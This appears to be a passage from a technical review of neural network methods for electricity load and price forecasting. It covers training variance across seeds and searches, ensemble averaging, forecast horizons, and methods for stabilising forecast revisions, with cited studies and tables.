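Training starts from random weights. The computer then takes the training data in small batches, usually in random order, and after each batch shifts the weights $w$ a little in the direction that lowers the error $L_B$ on that batch:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L_B(w),$$

where the step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error of a nonlinear network, plotted against its weights, has many valleys, and another starting point or another order of batches can lead into a different one. Some training methods add randomness on purpose, such as dropout, which switches off random nodes at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Chance also affects when training ends. Forecasters usually stop once the error on held-out validation data no longer falls, and if they pick those days at random, another draw can mean another stopping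 point.

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness contributes most to the variation between training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, cites studies that point to the starting weights, others that point to the order of the data, and one in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much variation as a completely new start. Jordan reproduced that last result, although it depended on the length of training. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, makes a run repeatable on the same data. But a network retrained daily is trained on slightly different data each time, and that may be enough to produce a different solution, so the forecast can change for reasons unrelated to the market.

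LEAR has almost none of this variation between training runs. The function it minimises is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys, so any method that reaches the minimum gives the same forecasts, barring rare ties between redundant inputs. The only setting to choose is the strength of the lasso penalty. Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, choose it from 100 candidate values by fitting the model seven times, each time testing on a different seventh of the data. If those sevenths are fixed blocks of days, a second run gives the same forecasts. Choosing them at random could change the forecasts slightly, but only by changing the penalty.

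A network's forecast can depend on random starting weights even when its training problem has a single exact solution. Echo state networks are an example. These recurrent networks keep their internal weights at random starting values, and the forecaster fits only the final layer, by penalised linear regression. For given internal weights and a given penalty, a formula yields the only solution, but drawing new internal weights changes the forecast. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Häußer (2026) tested these networks on thousands of monthly and quarterly series, mostly from business and economics, and found them about as accurate as ARIMA on the monthly ones.

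The search for settings also adds randomness. Before training, someone has to choose hyperparameters such as the number of nodes, the learning rate and the inputs. Lago and colleagues automate this with Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings at random, then repeatedly estimates how the validation error depends on the settings and uses that estimate to pick the next trial. The settings it has found when it stops depend partly on the early random trials. A large network is also so flexible that very different settings can fit the validation data about equally well, so there may be no clear best choice. This is probably why the team's four searches produced four networks whose results on the validation data were too similar to show which was best.

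### Four searches on the same German prices

Marcjasz and colleagues measured how much retraining matters for feed-forward networks with two hidden layers that forecast German day-ahead prices. The possible inputs were past prices, forecasts of load and renewable output, fuel and carbon prices, and markers for the day of the week. One version predicts a single price for each hour. The other two predict a probability distribution. One uses a normal curve, and the other uses Johnson's SU, a four-parameter curve that can be lopsided and allow for extreme prices.

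For each version, the team ran the whole search four times, with 2,048 trials per search. Each trial trained the network on three years of data and tested it on the following year, retraining every 28 days as a compromise. Training only once per trial gave very erratic results, and daily retraining would have taken about 364 times as long. The best network from each search then forecast a test period of 554 days, ending in December 2020, with daily retraining on the latest four years.

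The winners' validation errors were within 2 percent of each other, but their test errors differed by up to 10 percent. The 10 percent is a difference in CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), which the team approximates by the average pinball loss over 99 quantiles. CRPS evaluates the whole forecast distribution, so this gap isn't directly comparable with gaps in MAE. The spread may be smaller for single-number forecasts, as the MAEs of Lago and colleagues' four French networks spanned about 4 percent.

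The sizes of the winning networks differed far more than their errors. These are the four that use Johnson's SU:

| Search | Nodes in layer 1 | Nodes in layer 2 | Weights between the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 962 | 543,530 |
| 2 | 940 | 58 | 54,520 |
| 3 | 243 | 895 | 217,485 |
| 4 | 123 | 668 | 82,164 |

The choice of inputs varied less between searches. They mostly kept the prices of the last two days, the forecasts of load and renewable output, and the latest gas price. Longer searches would probably not have made the networks more similar, since most searches had stopped improving after about 1,000 trials.

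Selection may explain part of the jump from 2 to 10 percent. A trial's validation error can be written as $q+\varepsilon$, where $q$ is the error its settings would have in a typical year and $\varepsilon$ is the part due to luck in the validation year. A search that keeps the trial with the lowest validation error out of 2,048 favours trials with a low $\varepsilon$. Four searches can reach nearly the same validation error with different values of $q$ and $\varepsilon$, and only $q$ carries over to the next year.

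The 10 percent reflects differences in both the four networks' settings and their random starting weights. Most of it probably comes from the settings, because the team retrained each network every day. Each network's test error is therefore an average over hundreds of random starts, and luck in a single training run should largely cancel out.

The averages of the four networks were consistently better than any of the four alone. For single-number forecasts, the average had an MAE of 3.610 euros per megawatt-hour, 17 percent lower than LEAR's 4.372, which is itself an average over four windows of history. Part of LEAR's disadvantage is easy to remove. Marcjasz and colleagues also passed both sets of forecasts through a quantile regression, which reweights them using the previous 182 days. At the median of the resulting forecasts, LEAR's MAE fell to 4.161 and the networks' rose slightly to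 3.668, which reduced the gap to 12 percent.

The team also checked the prediction intervals. A 90 percent interval should miss the price on about 10 percent of days, or 55 of the 554. An hour of the day passes the Kupiec test if its number of misses is compatible with that rate, which here means roughly 42 to 69 misses. The last two columns show how many of the 24 hours pass.

| Forecast | CRPS | 50% interval | 90% interval |
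|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| LEAR with quantile regression | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Single-number networks with quantile regression | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Normal curve, averaged quantiles | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU, mixed distributions | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson's SU, averaged quantiles | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

Johnson's SU beats the normal curve by 3 to 4 percent on CRPS. This difference is smaller than the spread between runs of the same version, so a researcher with one run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. The single distributional networks also did worse than the single-number networks with quantile regression, and only their averages did better, so the paper's main result depends on averaging.

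The naive forecast had the best coverage. It repeats the price of the previous day or week and adds errors drawn from its own past errors. Its intervals contain the price about as often as they should, which none of the more accurate methods achieved for all hours. However, its CRPS is more than twice that of any other method in the table, which makes it a poor guide for a trader.

The averaging method also matters here. Suppose one network forecasts a mean price of 40 euros and another 60, each with a standard deviation of 5. Mixing the two distributions gives a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+100}\approx 11.2$, and the density dips in the middle. Averaging the quantiles gives the same mean but keeps the standard deviation at 5. For Johnson's SU, the two methods have nearly the same CRPS, but the mixtures fail the coverage test for almost every hour, presumably because differences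 between the networks' forecasts make the mixtures' intervals too wide.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that each of $M$ networks makes an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The average error contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each divided by $M^2$, so its variance is

$$\frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}.$$

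With $\rho = 0.6$ and $M = 4$, this is $0.6\sigma^2 + 0.1\sigma^2 = 0.7\sigma^2$, and the typical error, its square root, is 16 percent smaller than for one network. Sixteen networks would give $0.625\sigma^2$, and adding more could not reduce it below $0.6\sigma^2$.

Averaging the forecasts of several networks doesn't remove the error they have in common. The networks learn from the same history and use much the same inputs, so if the wind forecast is wrong or a large factory closes without notice, their forecasts are all wrong in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove bias either. If every network's forecast is 50 MW too low on a public holiday, the average is also 50 MW too low.

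Only the part of their error that the networks don't share affects run-to-run stability. The difference between the forecasts of two separately trained networks has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, which gives a standard deviation of $0.89\sigma$ for $\rho = 0.6$. If each forecast is instead the average of four separately trained networks, the standard deviation is $0.45\sigma$. Averaging four networks halves the standard deviation of the change from retraining, whatever the value of $\rho$.

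Real correlations may well be higher than 0.6. In France, Lago and colleagues' individual networks had MAEs of about 4.2, and the average of their forecasts had an MAE of 3.91. If the MAE falls in proportion to $\sigma$, that implies a correlation of around 0.8. Averaging even an unlimited number of networks would then lower the error by only about 10 percent.

### The small spreads of recent sequence models

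Recent papers on sequence forecasting report much smaller differences between runs than those found for the German networks, which are feed-forward. In *LEAPTS*, Pan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network that forecasts the coming period in segments of varying length, and repeated the training and evaluation with five seeds. On a public dataset of hourly electricity use by 321 customers, the mean squared error was 0.118 and the 95 percent error bar rounded to zero.

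Two other papers allow a similar check on ETT, a public dataset of load and oil temperature readings from electrical transformers on the power grid. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) tests a transformer model that cuts the history into patches of varying length, and *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) uses the iTransformer model. The last column gives the standard deviation across seeds as a percentage of the average error.

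| Model | Dataset | Hours forecast | Seeds | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch transformer | ETTh1 | 96 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Patch transformer | ETTh1 | 720 | 5 | 2.8% |
| Patch transformer | ETTh2 | 96 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Patch transformer | ETTh2 | 720 | 5 | 2.7% |
| iTransformer | ETTh1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0% |
| iTransformer | ETTh1 | 24 | 3 | 0.4% |

The figures for the patch transformer refer to squared errors, so in terms of RMSE they would be about half as large.

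These numbers are compatible with the German result because the experiments repeat fewer steps. The patch transformer had the same settings for all seeds. Pan and colleagues describe repeating the training and evaluation, but not the choice of layers and sizes. A network with fixed settings may reach nearly the same accuracy each time it is trained, while two searches for settings may produce networks that perform differently the following year. A utility should therefore expect a smaller spread in accuracy if it tunes once and then only retrains than if it tunes again every year.

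Even a small spread between training runs matters when models have similar errors. On ETTm1, a version of the dataset with 15-minute readings, Pan and colleagues' network has an error of 0.244, with a 95 percent error bar of ±0.003, and the best competing model has an error of 0.247. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* compares ways of adjusting a trained model as new data arrive. One method, SOLID, cut the iTransformer's one-hour error by 4 percent with one random seed and by 0.2 percent with another. The paper's own method cut it by 6.6 to 8.2 percent across all three seeds, so that gain is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed.

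Researchers also tend to repeat training only for their own method. *An Adaptive Physics-Guided Framework for Lithium-Ion Battery Temperature Forecasting* (2026) reports results from three seeds for the new method and from a single run for each rival. On the second of its two datasets, the new method had a lower error than the best rival with all three seeds when forecasting one step ahead, with two seeds at ten steps, and with none at thirty. Single runs can't show how much the rivals' results vary between training runs, a limitation noted in the paper.

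The strongest evidence that seeds hardly matter comes from finance. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) compares nine types of network with three seeds each. After excluding an outlying LSTM and rescaling the errors, it found that the type of network explained 68 percent of the variance in error and the seed 0.02 percent. The figure for the seed may understate the role of luck, because there is no reason why the same seed should suit every network. If the analysis counts only a seed's average effect across networks, luck that helps one network and hurts another ends up in the unexplained 32 percent. But the paper also reports that the rankings were stable across seeds, which this objection doesn't explain.

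### Repeated searches and repeated runs on electricity demand

*SutraNets* (Bergsma, Zeyl and Guo, 2023) tests a sequence model in a way that is closer to the German experiment. Its method splits a series into interleaved parts, such as every sixth hour, and gives each part its own LSTM. The paper compares this method with a standard LSTM on week-long forecasts of electricity use by 321 customers. In the main run, absolute errors summed to 9.3 percent of total consumption for the new method and 10.6 percent for the standard LSTM.

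They then repeated the whole search four more times with other seeds. The standard LSTM varied much more from search to search than the new method, but the new method had the lower error every time. A 12 percent gap between two sequence models can therefore persist when the tuning is repeated. But each search covered only 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the architecture fixed, so the searches had less room to diverge than those in Germany.

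Oviedo (2025), in *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks*, trained ten LSTM architectures once each on hourly demand in the province of Córdoba. Eight of them had validation errors between 4.08 and 4.35 percent, but their test errors ranged from 3.99 to 5.66 percent. This looks like the German pattern of similar validation errors followed by large differences. Oviedo acknowledges that the results of single runs may partly reflect random factors such as the starting weights.

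A second search covered 72 combinations of training settings for the best architecture. The top three differed only in batch size and had errors of 3.30, 3.37 and 3.42 percent. Oviedo ranked them on the test data, which favours lucky runs, and then trained each of the three 30 more times with different seeds. Detecting differences this small takes about that many runs. If a model's error varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and a researcher trains each of two models $n$ times, the difference between their average errors has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/n}$ percent. For a true difference of 1 percent to reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors, $n$ has to be about 30.

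Training many copies of a network and keeping the best one may do little to improve results on new data. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Nearly all of the difference between runs came from how well each network happened to suit the particular images it was tested on.

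The exceptions occurred when training was unstable or when the test data differed from the training data. In energy forecasting the test data always come from after the training period, so the second exception may be common, and retrained copies may really differ in quality. Forecasters still can't reliably tell from last year's data which copy will suit next year, so averaging the copies is safer than picking one.

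### Models that the user does not train

Using a fixed pretrained model zero-shot avoids most of this variation. Its weights don't change, so the same history and settings give the same forecast each time, apart from rounding differences between machines. Some models forecast by drawing random futures, which adds a little noise, but more draws reduce it. If the futures follow a normal distribution, the median of 20 draws has a standard error of 28 percent of the distribution's standard deviation, and the median of 500 draws about 6 percent. Bergsma and colleagues' models also forecast by sampling, and with 500 draws their overall test error barely changed from one repeat to the next.

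A pretrained model's forecasts still depend on the random seed used in training. Users can't see how much, because the developer has released only one trained copy, with none from other seeds to compare it with. Fine-tuning brings back some run-to-run variation because it again processes data in random order.

A new version of a pretrained model can change every forecast at once. Chronos-2, for example, has different weights from Amazon's early Chronos models and, unlike them, can use covariates. A new version with a lower average error across many datasets may still forecast worse for a particular substation on January evenings. An engineer can compare LEAR's new coefficients with yesterday's, but the practical way to check a new pretrained model is to run both versions on the past year and compare their forecasts hour by hour. A utility that has downloaded the old weights can always do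 this, and can keep using them if the new version performs worse. A utility that sends its data to a provider's online service may have to switch when the provider retires the old version.

Even an improvement can cause trouble, because people adapt to a model's errors. If the old version was 150 MW too low at the evening peak, operators may have learned to add 150 MW by hand. If the new version has no such bias and nobody tells them, their corrected forecast will be 150 MW too high.

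## How do forecasts hold up over longer horizons and from one update to the next?

Forecast errors grow with the horizon whatever the model, but in a 2026 test on household demand they grew only modestly between one day and one week ahead. For forecasts up to a year ahead, a generalized additive model had lower errors than a small feed-forward network in most of 24 European countries, and there is little evidence on deep sequence models at that range. The forecast for a given hour also changes as new data arrive. Experiments outside energy suggest that neural network forecasts change about as much between updates as classical ones, and that forecasters can make these changes much smaller while losing little accuracy.

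### Recursive and direct forecasting

A model that predicts one hour ahead can forecast a whole day *recursively*, using each prediction as input for the next, as ARIMA does. In *direct* forecasting, the model predicts each hour from the observed history. Forecasters can fit a separate model for each hour, as Lago and colleagues do with LEAR, or train one network to output all the hours together, as they do with the DNN. LSTMs and transformers can forecast recursively or directly.

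A one-line autoregression shows how recursive errors build up. Let $x_t$ be the distance of load from its normal level at hour $t$, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + e_{t+1},$$

where $e_{t+1}$ is a random surprise. The best forecast for $h$ hours ahead is $\varphi^h x_t$. A recursive forecaster has only an estimate $\hat\varphi$ and arrives at $\hat\varphi^h x_t$. Say that $\varphi$ is 0.9, the estimate is 0.95, and load is now 100 MW above normal. One hour ahead, the forecast is 95 MW above normal when it should be 90, an error of 5 MW. Thirteen hours ahead, it is 51 MW when it should be 25, an error of 26 MW, because the same small mistake has entered the calculation 13 times.

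A direct model regresses $x_{t+13}$ on $x_t$ and so estimates the 0.25 without passing through the hours between. But it needs a separate coefficient for every horizon, each with its own estimation noise, while the recursive model needs only one. If the one-hour model has the right form, recursion usually does better. Separately fitted models can also produce inconsistent forecasts, such as a dip at 6 p.m. between high values at 5 and 7. A network that outputs all hours together shares most of its weights between them, which reduces both problems, but it can forecast only up to a fixed horizon. Recursive networks usually receive true past values in training but their own predictions in use, so the training doesn't prepare them for the errors they feed back.

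Neither approach removes the surprises themselves. Even with the true $\varphi$, the error $h$ hours ahead has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one surprise. With $\sigma = 20$ MW, this is 20 MW one hour ahead, 39 MW six hours ahead and 46 MW a day ahead. After that it hardly grows, because the current deviation says almost nothing about hours so far off and the forecast falls back on the normal pattern.

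### One day to one week ahead in single households

Errors on real data flatten out in a similar way. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on two public datasets. One contains hourly readings from London, and the study used 560 of its households, from January 2013 to early 2014. The other, Pecan Street, has 15-minute readings from 73 homes in Texas, New York and California. Three of the models are transformers (PatchTST, iTransformer and Crossformer), and one is DLinear, the linear model that Zeng and colleagues had used to challenge transformers. The other five are feed-forward, convolutional or related networks, and none of the nine is an LSTM. Each model used a stretch of a household's past consumption to predict the next day, four days or week. All nine had the same training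 budget and their default settings.

The table gives the lowest mean squared error that any of the nine reached in London.

| History supplied | Next day | Next four days | Next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| Four days | 0.143 | 0.153 | 0.156 |
| One week | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| Four weeks | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.146 |

Extending the forecast from one day to one week raises the squared error by 9 to 14 percent, or the RMSE by 4 to 7 percent. These figures somewhat understate how much the error grows, because the error for each horizon is averaged over every hour up to that horizon. With a week of history as input, the averages for the three horizons imply a squared error of about 0.133 for the first day, 0.148 for days two to four and 0.158 for days five to seven.

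The amount of history matters more than the horizon here. A model given one week of history predicts the next week with a lower error (0.150) than a model given one day predicts the next day (0.165). Most of the benefit comes from the first week of history, which includes a full weekly cycle. Going from one week to four lowers the next-day error by only 4 percent. For the longer horizons, the lowest error is the same with two weeks of history as with four, and for some models, including iTransformer, the extra data make the week-ahead forecast slightly worse.

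Kavoosighafi and colleagues also ran two classical baselines, a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the previous day and a seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) with a daily cycle. These are the next-day errors in London when the networks had one day of history:

| Model | Mean squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| SARIMA | 0.196 | 0.246 |
| DLinear | 0.177 | 0.227 |
| PatchTST | 0.167 | 0.214 |
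| Crossformer | 0.165 | 0.217 |

The best network's squared error is 16 percent below SARIMA's, or about 8 percent in RMSE. DLinear achieves more than half of that improvement without any nonlinear function, so much of the gain must have another source. One possible source is the amount of training data, because Kavoosighafi and colleagues fitted a separate SARIMA to each household but trained each of the nine models on all 560 households. SARIMA was also a weak baseline, with a higher absolute error than simply repeating the previous day's values. On Pecan Street, both baselines did worse than always forecasting the average would have. The test included no GAM or temperature regression, so it provides little evidence about the methods a utility would use for a whole region.

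The nine models differed very little in London. Kavoosighafi and colleagues measured the differences by the probability that one model has a larger error than another on a randomly chosen forecast window, where 50 percent means no difference. It stayed between 46.7 and 53.3 percent for all pairs of models, horizons and lengths of history, but most of the differences were statistically significant because there were so many windows to compare. With four weeks of history, TSMixer, a feed-forward network, came within 1.5 percent of PatchTST's next-day error with about half the training time.

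On the Pecan Street data, the choice of model mattered more as the horizon grew. For week-ahead forecasts from one day of history, DLinear had a larger error than TiDE, another feed-forward network, in about 63 percent of windows, which is a small effect by the convention Kavoosighafi and colleagues use. More elaborate designs were not always more accurate. Crossformer also had a larger error than TiDE in about 62 percent of windows. Kavoosighafi and colleagues conclude that architecture matters mainly at longer horizons and on more varied households, but only the Pecan Street results support the part about horizons. On the London data, the gap between the best and worst model generally stayed the same or narrowed as the horizon grew.

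A breakdown by type of household does not clearly favour transformers. In London's poorest group, PatchTST's squared error for the next week was 0.134, compared with 0.174 to 0.192 for the non-transformers, but the group had only seven households and the whole spread between models was smaller than one standard error. All nine models lost accuracy to a similar degree when consumption spiked abnormally.

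### Weeks to a year ahead

Utilities use *mid-term* forecasts, which look a few weeks to a year ahead, to plan maintenance and buy fuel. Weather forecasts for a particular hour are not useful at that range, so the model has to rely on the calendar, typical temperatures and the general level of demand.

Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, forecast every hour of the coming 52 weeks in 24 European countries. For each country they drew 100 starting dates between 2019 and 2023 and fitted the models to the four years before each date. Their GAM has smooth curves for temperature, the hour of the day, week and year, and individual holidays. It also has a slowly moving level, which exponential smoothing estimates from what the curves leave unexplained. A final autoregression on the remaining errors improves forecasts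 for the first two or three weeks by about 10 percent. The table gives the MAE in gigawatts and its sum over all 24 countries.

| Model | France | Germany | 24 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour last year | 4.54 | 3.34 | 20.5 |
| Feed-forward network | 3.74 | 2.77 | 17.6 |
| GAM | 3.76 | 2.32 | 16.8 |
| GAM without the moving level | 3.53 | 2.40 | 16.1 |

The full GAM's total error is about 5 percent below the network's, although the network has the lower error in eight of the 24 countries. Without its moving level term, the GAM has the lower error in all 24. Most of the error that the level term added came from the spring of 2020, when the GAM projected the low demand of the first lockdowns over the whole following year. Zimmermann and Ziel still advise keeping the term, because demand does shift permanently at other times.

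The network in this comparison was very small, with one hidden layer of about five nodes. Its inputs were temperature, the calendar and holidays, with no past load to show the recent level of demand. This comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about how a modern transformer would perform. Researchers have built deeper models for mid-term forecasting. In 2020, *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* applied N-BEATS, a deep stack of feed-forward layers, and *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* combined an LSTM with a classical method. The hybrid forecasts monthly demand, a much coarser task than predicting 8,736 separate hours. Zimmermann and Ziel describe work on hourly mid-term forecasts as scarce.

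A classical model can forecast over even longer horizons. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) fitted a GAM combined with SARIMA to one year of a district's demand and tested it on the next 11 years. The RMSE was 346 kilowatts, about 5 percent of the district's 2017 peak. A deep network would probably struggle to learn a yearly pattern from a single year of one series, unless it had already learned the pattern in pretraining.

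### When the forecast for the same hour keeps changing

A forecaster who predicts the next 24 hours and updates every hour makes 24 forecasts of 6 p.m. tomorrow. In *On Forecast Stability*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) call the agreement between these forecasts *vertical stability*, which is the same as revision stability. They call smoothness from one hour to the next within a single forecast *horizontal stability*. Horizontal stability is rarely a goal for electricity, since demand climbs steeply in the morning and a smooth forecast would miss that rise.

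Suppose the true load for a given hour is 1,000 MW. One model's successive forecasts for that hour are 1,020, 980 and 1,020 MW, and another's are 1,020 MW all three times. Every forecast is wrong by 20 MW, so the models are equally accurate at every horizon, but the first model's forecast changes by 40 MW at each update. A trader who follows it buys 1,020 MWh, sells 40 and buys 40 back. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost 1 euro per MWh traded, the two adjustments cost 80 euros and leave the trader with the original position. A grid operator might need to run a small gas plant if the load is 1,020 MW but not if it is 980 MW. Following the first model could then mean ordering the plant to start, cancelling the order and ordering it again, with some wasted fuel and extra wear each time.

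The cost of forecasts that shift between updates depends on how many decisions people base on them. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated a seller of perishable goods who places an order and can change it twice, at a rising price. One forecaster approached the true demand from one side, while the other was equally accurate at each step but jumped between too high and too low. The seller earned between 0.8 and 3.5 percent more profit with the steadier forecasts. When the seller placed a single order at the last opportunity, the two forecasters did equally well, but profits were lower because late orders cost more.

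A bidder in a day-ahead auction, like the seller who waits, can use the latest forecasts. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of British prices, takes only the latest demand and wind forecasts available at 09:20 on the morning of the auction, so earlier versions have no effect. An operator of slow power stations can't wait. *Managing Risk using Rolling Forecasts in Energy-Limited and Stochastic Energy Systems* (2024) models an operator who commits only to the decisions that are due now and adjusts later ones as wind forecasts improve, which limits the harm from revisions without removing it. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), cites some direct evidence from energy management. Genov and colleagues found that where changing plans is costly, steadier forecasts give better results even at equal accuracy.

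Some revisions are worth making. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heat wave that raises a load forecast from 45 to 65 gigawatts in time for the operator to activate reserve plants. A model that never changed its forecast would be stable but could cause a blackout. A good model should change its forecast exactly as much as the new information justifies. In the autoregression above, a surprise of $e$ changes the forecast for $h$ hours later by $\varphi^h e$. With $\varphi = 0.9$, a surprise of 50 MW changes the forecast for 12 hours later by 14 MW. A network has no such simple rule, so the only way to find out how much its forecasts change is to record them.

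### Blending new forecasts with old ones

Most experiments on reducing forecast revisions come from outside energy. They use retail sales, tourism figures and the general datasets from the M forecasting competitions, which include many business and economic series.

The simplest method needs no change to the model. Godahewa and colleagues replace each new forecast with a weighted average of itself and the previous forecast for the same period:

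$$\tilde y_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,\hat y_{\text{new}} + w\,\tilde y_{\text{old}}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the sequence 1,020, 980, 1,020 becomes 1,020, 1,000, 1,010. The blended forecasts change less from one update to the next, and they are also more accurate because the original errors had opposite signs. Godahewa and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with five kinds of model, including N-BEATS, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. On some datasets blending improved both accuracy and stability, and on the others it greatly improved stability but slightly reduced accuracy. Because blending uses only the forecasts themselves, it also works when a forecaster switches models or someone adjusts the forecasts by hand.

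Potosnak and colleagues tested a similar kind of averaging on LSTMs, transformers and other networks. It reduced the typical size of revisions by about 10 to 13 percent without changing accuracy. For pretrained models, including Chronos-2, it reduced the size of revisions by about 10 percent and accuracy by less than 0.1 percent.

These results may not apply fully to electricity, where a large revision often follows a new weather forecast. If each degree adds 40 MW of air conditioning load and tomorrow's temperature forecast rises by two degrees, the load forecast should rise by 80 MW at once, but blending delays the increase. In the heat wave example, a weight of 0.5 would turn the jump from 45 to 65 gigawatts into 55 at the first update, 60 at the next and 62.5 after that. An operator could avoid this delay by lowering $w$ whenever the weather forecast changes sharply, but the published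 averages don't show how well that would work.

### Training a model to revise less

Another approach puts the revisions into the training itself. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025), in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability*, train N-BEATS to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{error}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\,\text{change}(\hat y, \hat y_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\hat y_{\text{old}}$ is the forecast that the same network makes from a history ending one period earlier. In the 1,000 MW example with $\lambda = 0.25$ and absolute differences, moving from 1,020 to 980 gives a loss of $0.75\times20 + 0.25\times40 = 25$, and staying at 1,020 gives 15. If $\lambda$ is too high, the network can reach a low loss by predicting almost the same value every time. Caljon and colleagues therefore also tried changing $\lambda$ during training. Their own method draws it at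 random at each step, up to a chosen maximum.

The tests of all versions used monthly series from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. Both measures are relative to a series' usual month-to-month change, and lower is better.

| Method | M3 error | M4 error | M3 change | M4 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, no penalty | 1.088 | 1.266 | 0.393 | 0.556 |
| N-BEATS, larger fixed $\lambda$ | 1.088 | 1.274 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
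| N-BEATS, random $\lambda$ with higher maximum | 1.082 | 1.257 | 0.349 | 0.460 |
| Theta | 1.094 | 1.406 | 0.366 | 0.526 |
| ARIMA | 1.044 | 1.271 | 0.419 | 0.571 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.048 | 1.322 | 0.411 | 0.594 |

On M4, the larger fixed penalty cut revisions by 35 percent and raised the error by 0.6 percent. The random version cut them by 17 percent and lowered the error slightly. A penalty can therefore improve accuracy, probably because it makes the network less sensitive to noise. More aggressive schemes lost too much accuracy. One cut revisions by 74 percent but raised the error by 21 percent.

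Even without a penalty, N-BEATS revised its forecasts 3 to 6 percent less than exponential smoothing and ARIMA did, but more than Theta, a classical method that combines a trend line with exponential smoothing. Each N-BEATS forecast was the median of five trained networks, which reduces revisions somewhat, so a single network might compare less well.

Classical models can benefit from the same idea. Ma and colleagues trained a seasonal autoregressive model on hourly M4 series with a score that rewards both accuracy over many horizons and small revisions. Compared with ordinary fitting, this reduced the variance of the forecasts for each hour by 15.8 percent. Squared error was 3.9 percent higher one hour ahead but lower from three hours ahead onward, by up to about 6 percent at 9 to 12 hours. Ordinary fitting minimizes only the one-step-ahead error, and recursion carries the remaining errors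 into later forecasts, so the score may have helped mainly by fitting the model to later hours as well.

How often a model is refitted also affects the stability of its forecasts. Van Belle and colleagues describe a study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos in which exponential smoothing gave more stable forecasts when updated less often, with comparable or better accuracy. For LightGBM on retail sales, less frequent updates made the forecasts slightly less stable. Daily recalibration may therefore make a classical forecast somewhat less stable, though price forecasters have to weigh this against the accuracy it brings.

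### Revisions to a whole range

A probabilistic forecast can be unstable even when its centre stays put. If the 90 percent quantile keeps jumping, an operator who sets reserves by it has to keep changing the reserves. Van Belle and colleagues measure the movement between two forecast distributions by the average distance between their quantiles:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |Q_{\text{new}}(\alpha) - Q_{\text{old}}(\alpha)|\,d\alpha,$$

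where $Q(\alpha)$ is the quantile at level $\alpha$. If the whole distribution shifts by 40 MW, $W_1$ is 40. If a normal curve stays centred at 1,000 MW but its standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40 MW, $W_1$ is about 16.

They added this distance as a penalty to a network based on N-BEATS that outputs the quantiles of all future periods directly. The table shows how much smaller the revisions became for a given loss of accuracy (measured by CRPS) on monthly M4 series and daily Walmart sales.

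| Accuracy given up | Smaller revisions, M4 | Smaller revisions, Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |

Exponential smoothing was less accurate and less stable than the unpenalised network. On M4, its CRPS was 7 to 8 percent higher and its revisions were 13 percent larger. Blending a little of the old forecast into the new one worked nearly as well as the penalty. Giving the old forecast a weight of 0.25 made revisions on M4 22 percent smaller and reduced accuracy by 0.8 percent. A utility could try this on its existing model before paying for a new one.

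Unlike blending with a single weight, the penalty lets a forecaster steady the part of the distribution that matters most, by giving some quantiles more weight in the integral. A grid operator might steady the upper tail of demand, which determines how much reserve to hold, and let the centre move freely with the weather.

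## How much data does a neural forecaster need?

A network trained from scratch on one site seems to need most of a year of data. In a test on groups of London households, three kinds of network trained on six months of data had larger errors than a forecast that repeats last week's load. With nine months of data, their errors were smaller than that forecast's. Foundation models need only a few weeks of history from a new series because they have already learned from others. In a 2026 benchmark of energy data, foundation models given weather forecasts as inputs had clearly lower errors than tree ensembles. They have little or no lead over good classical price models.

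### Why short records favour small models

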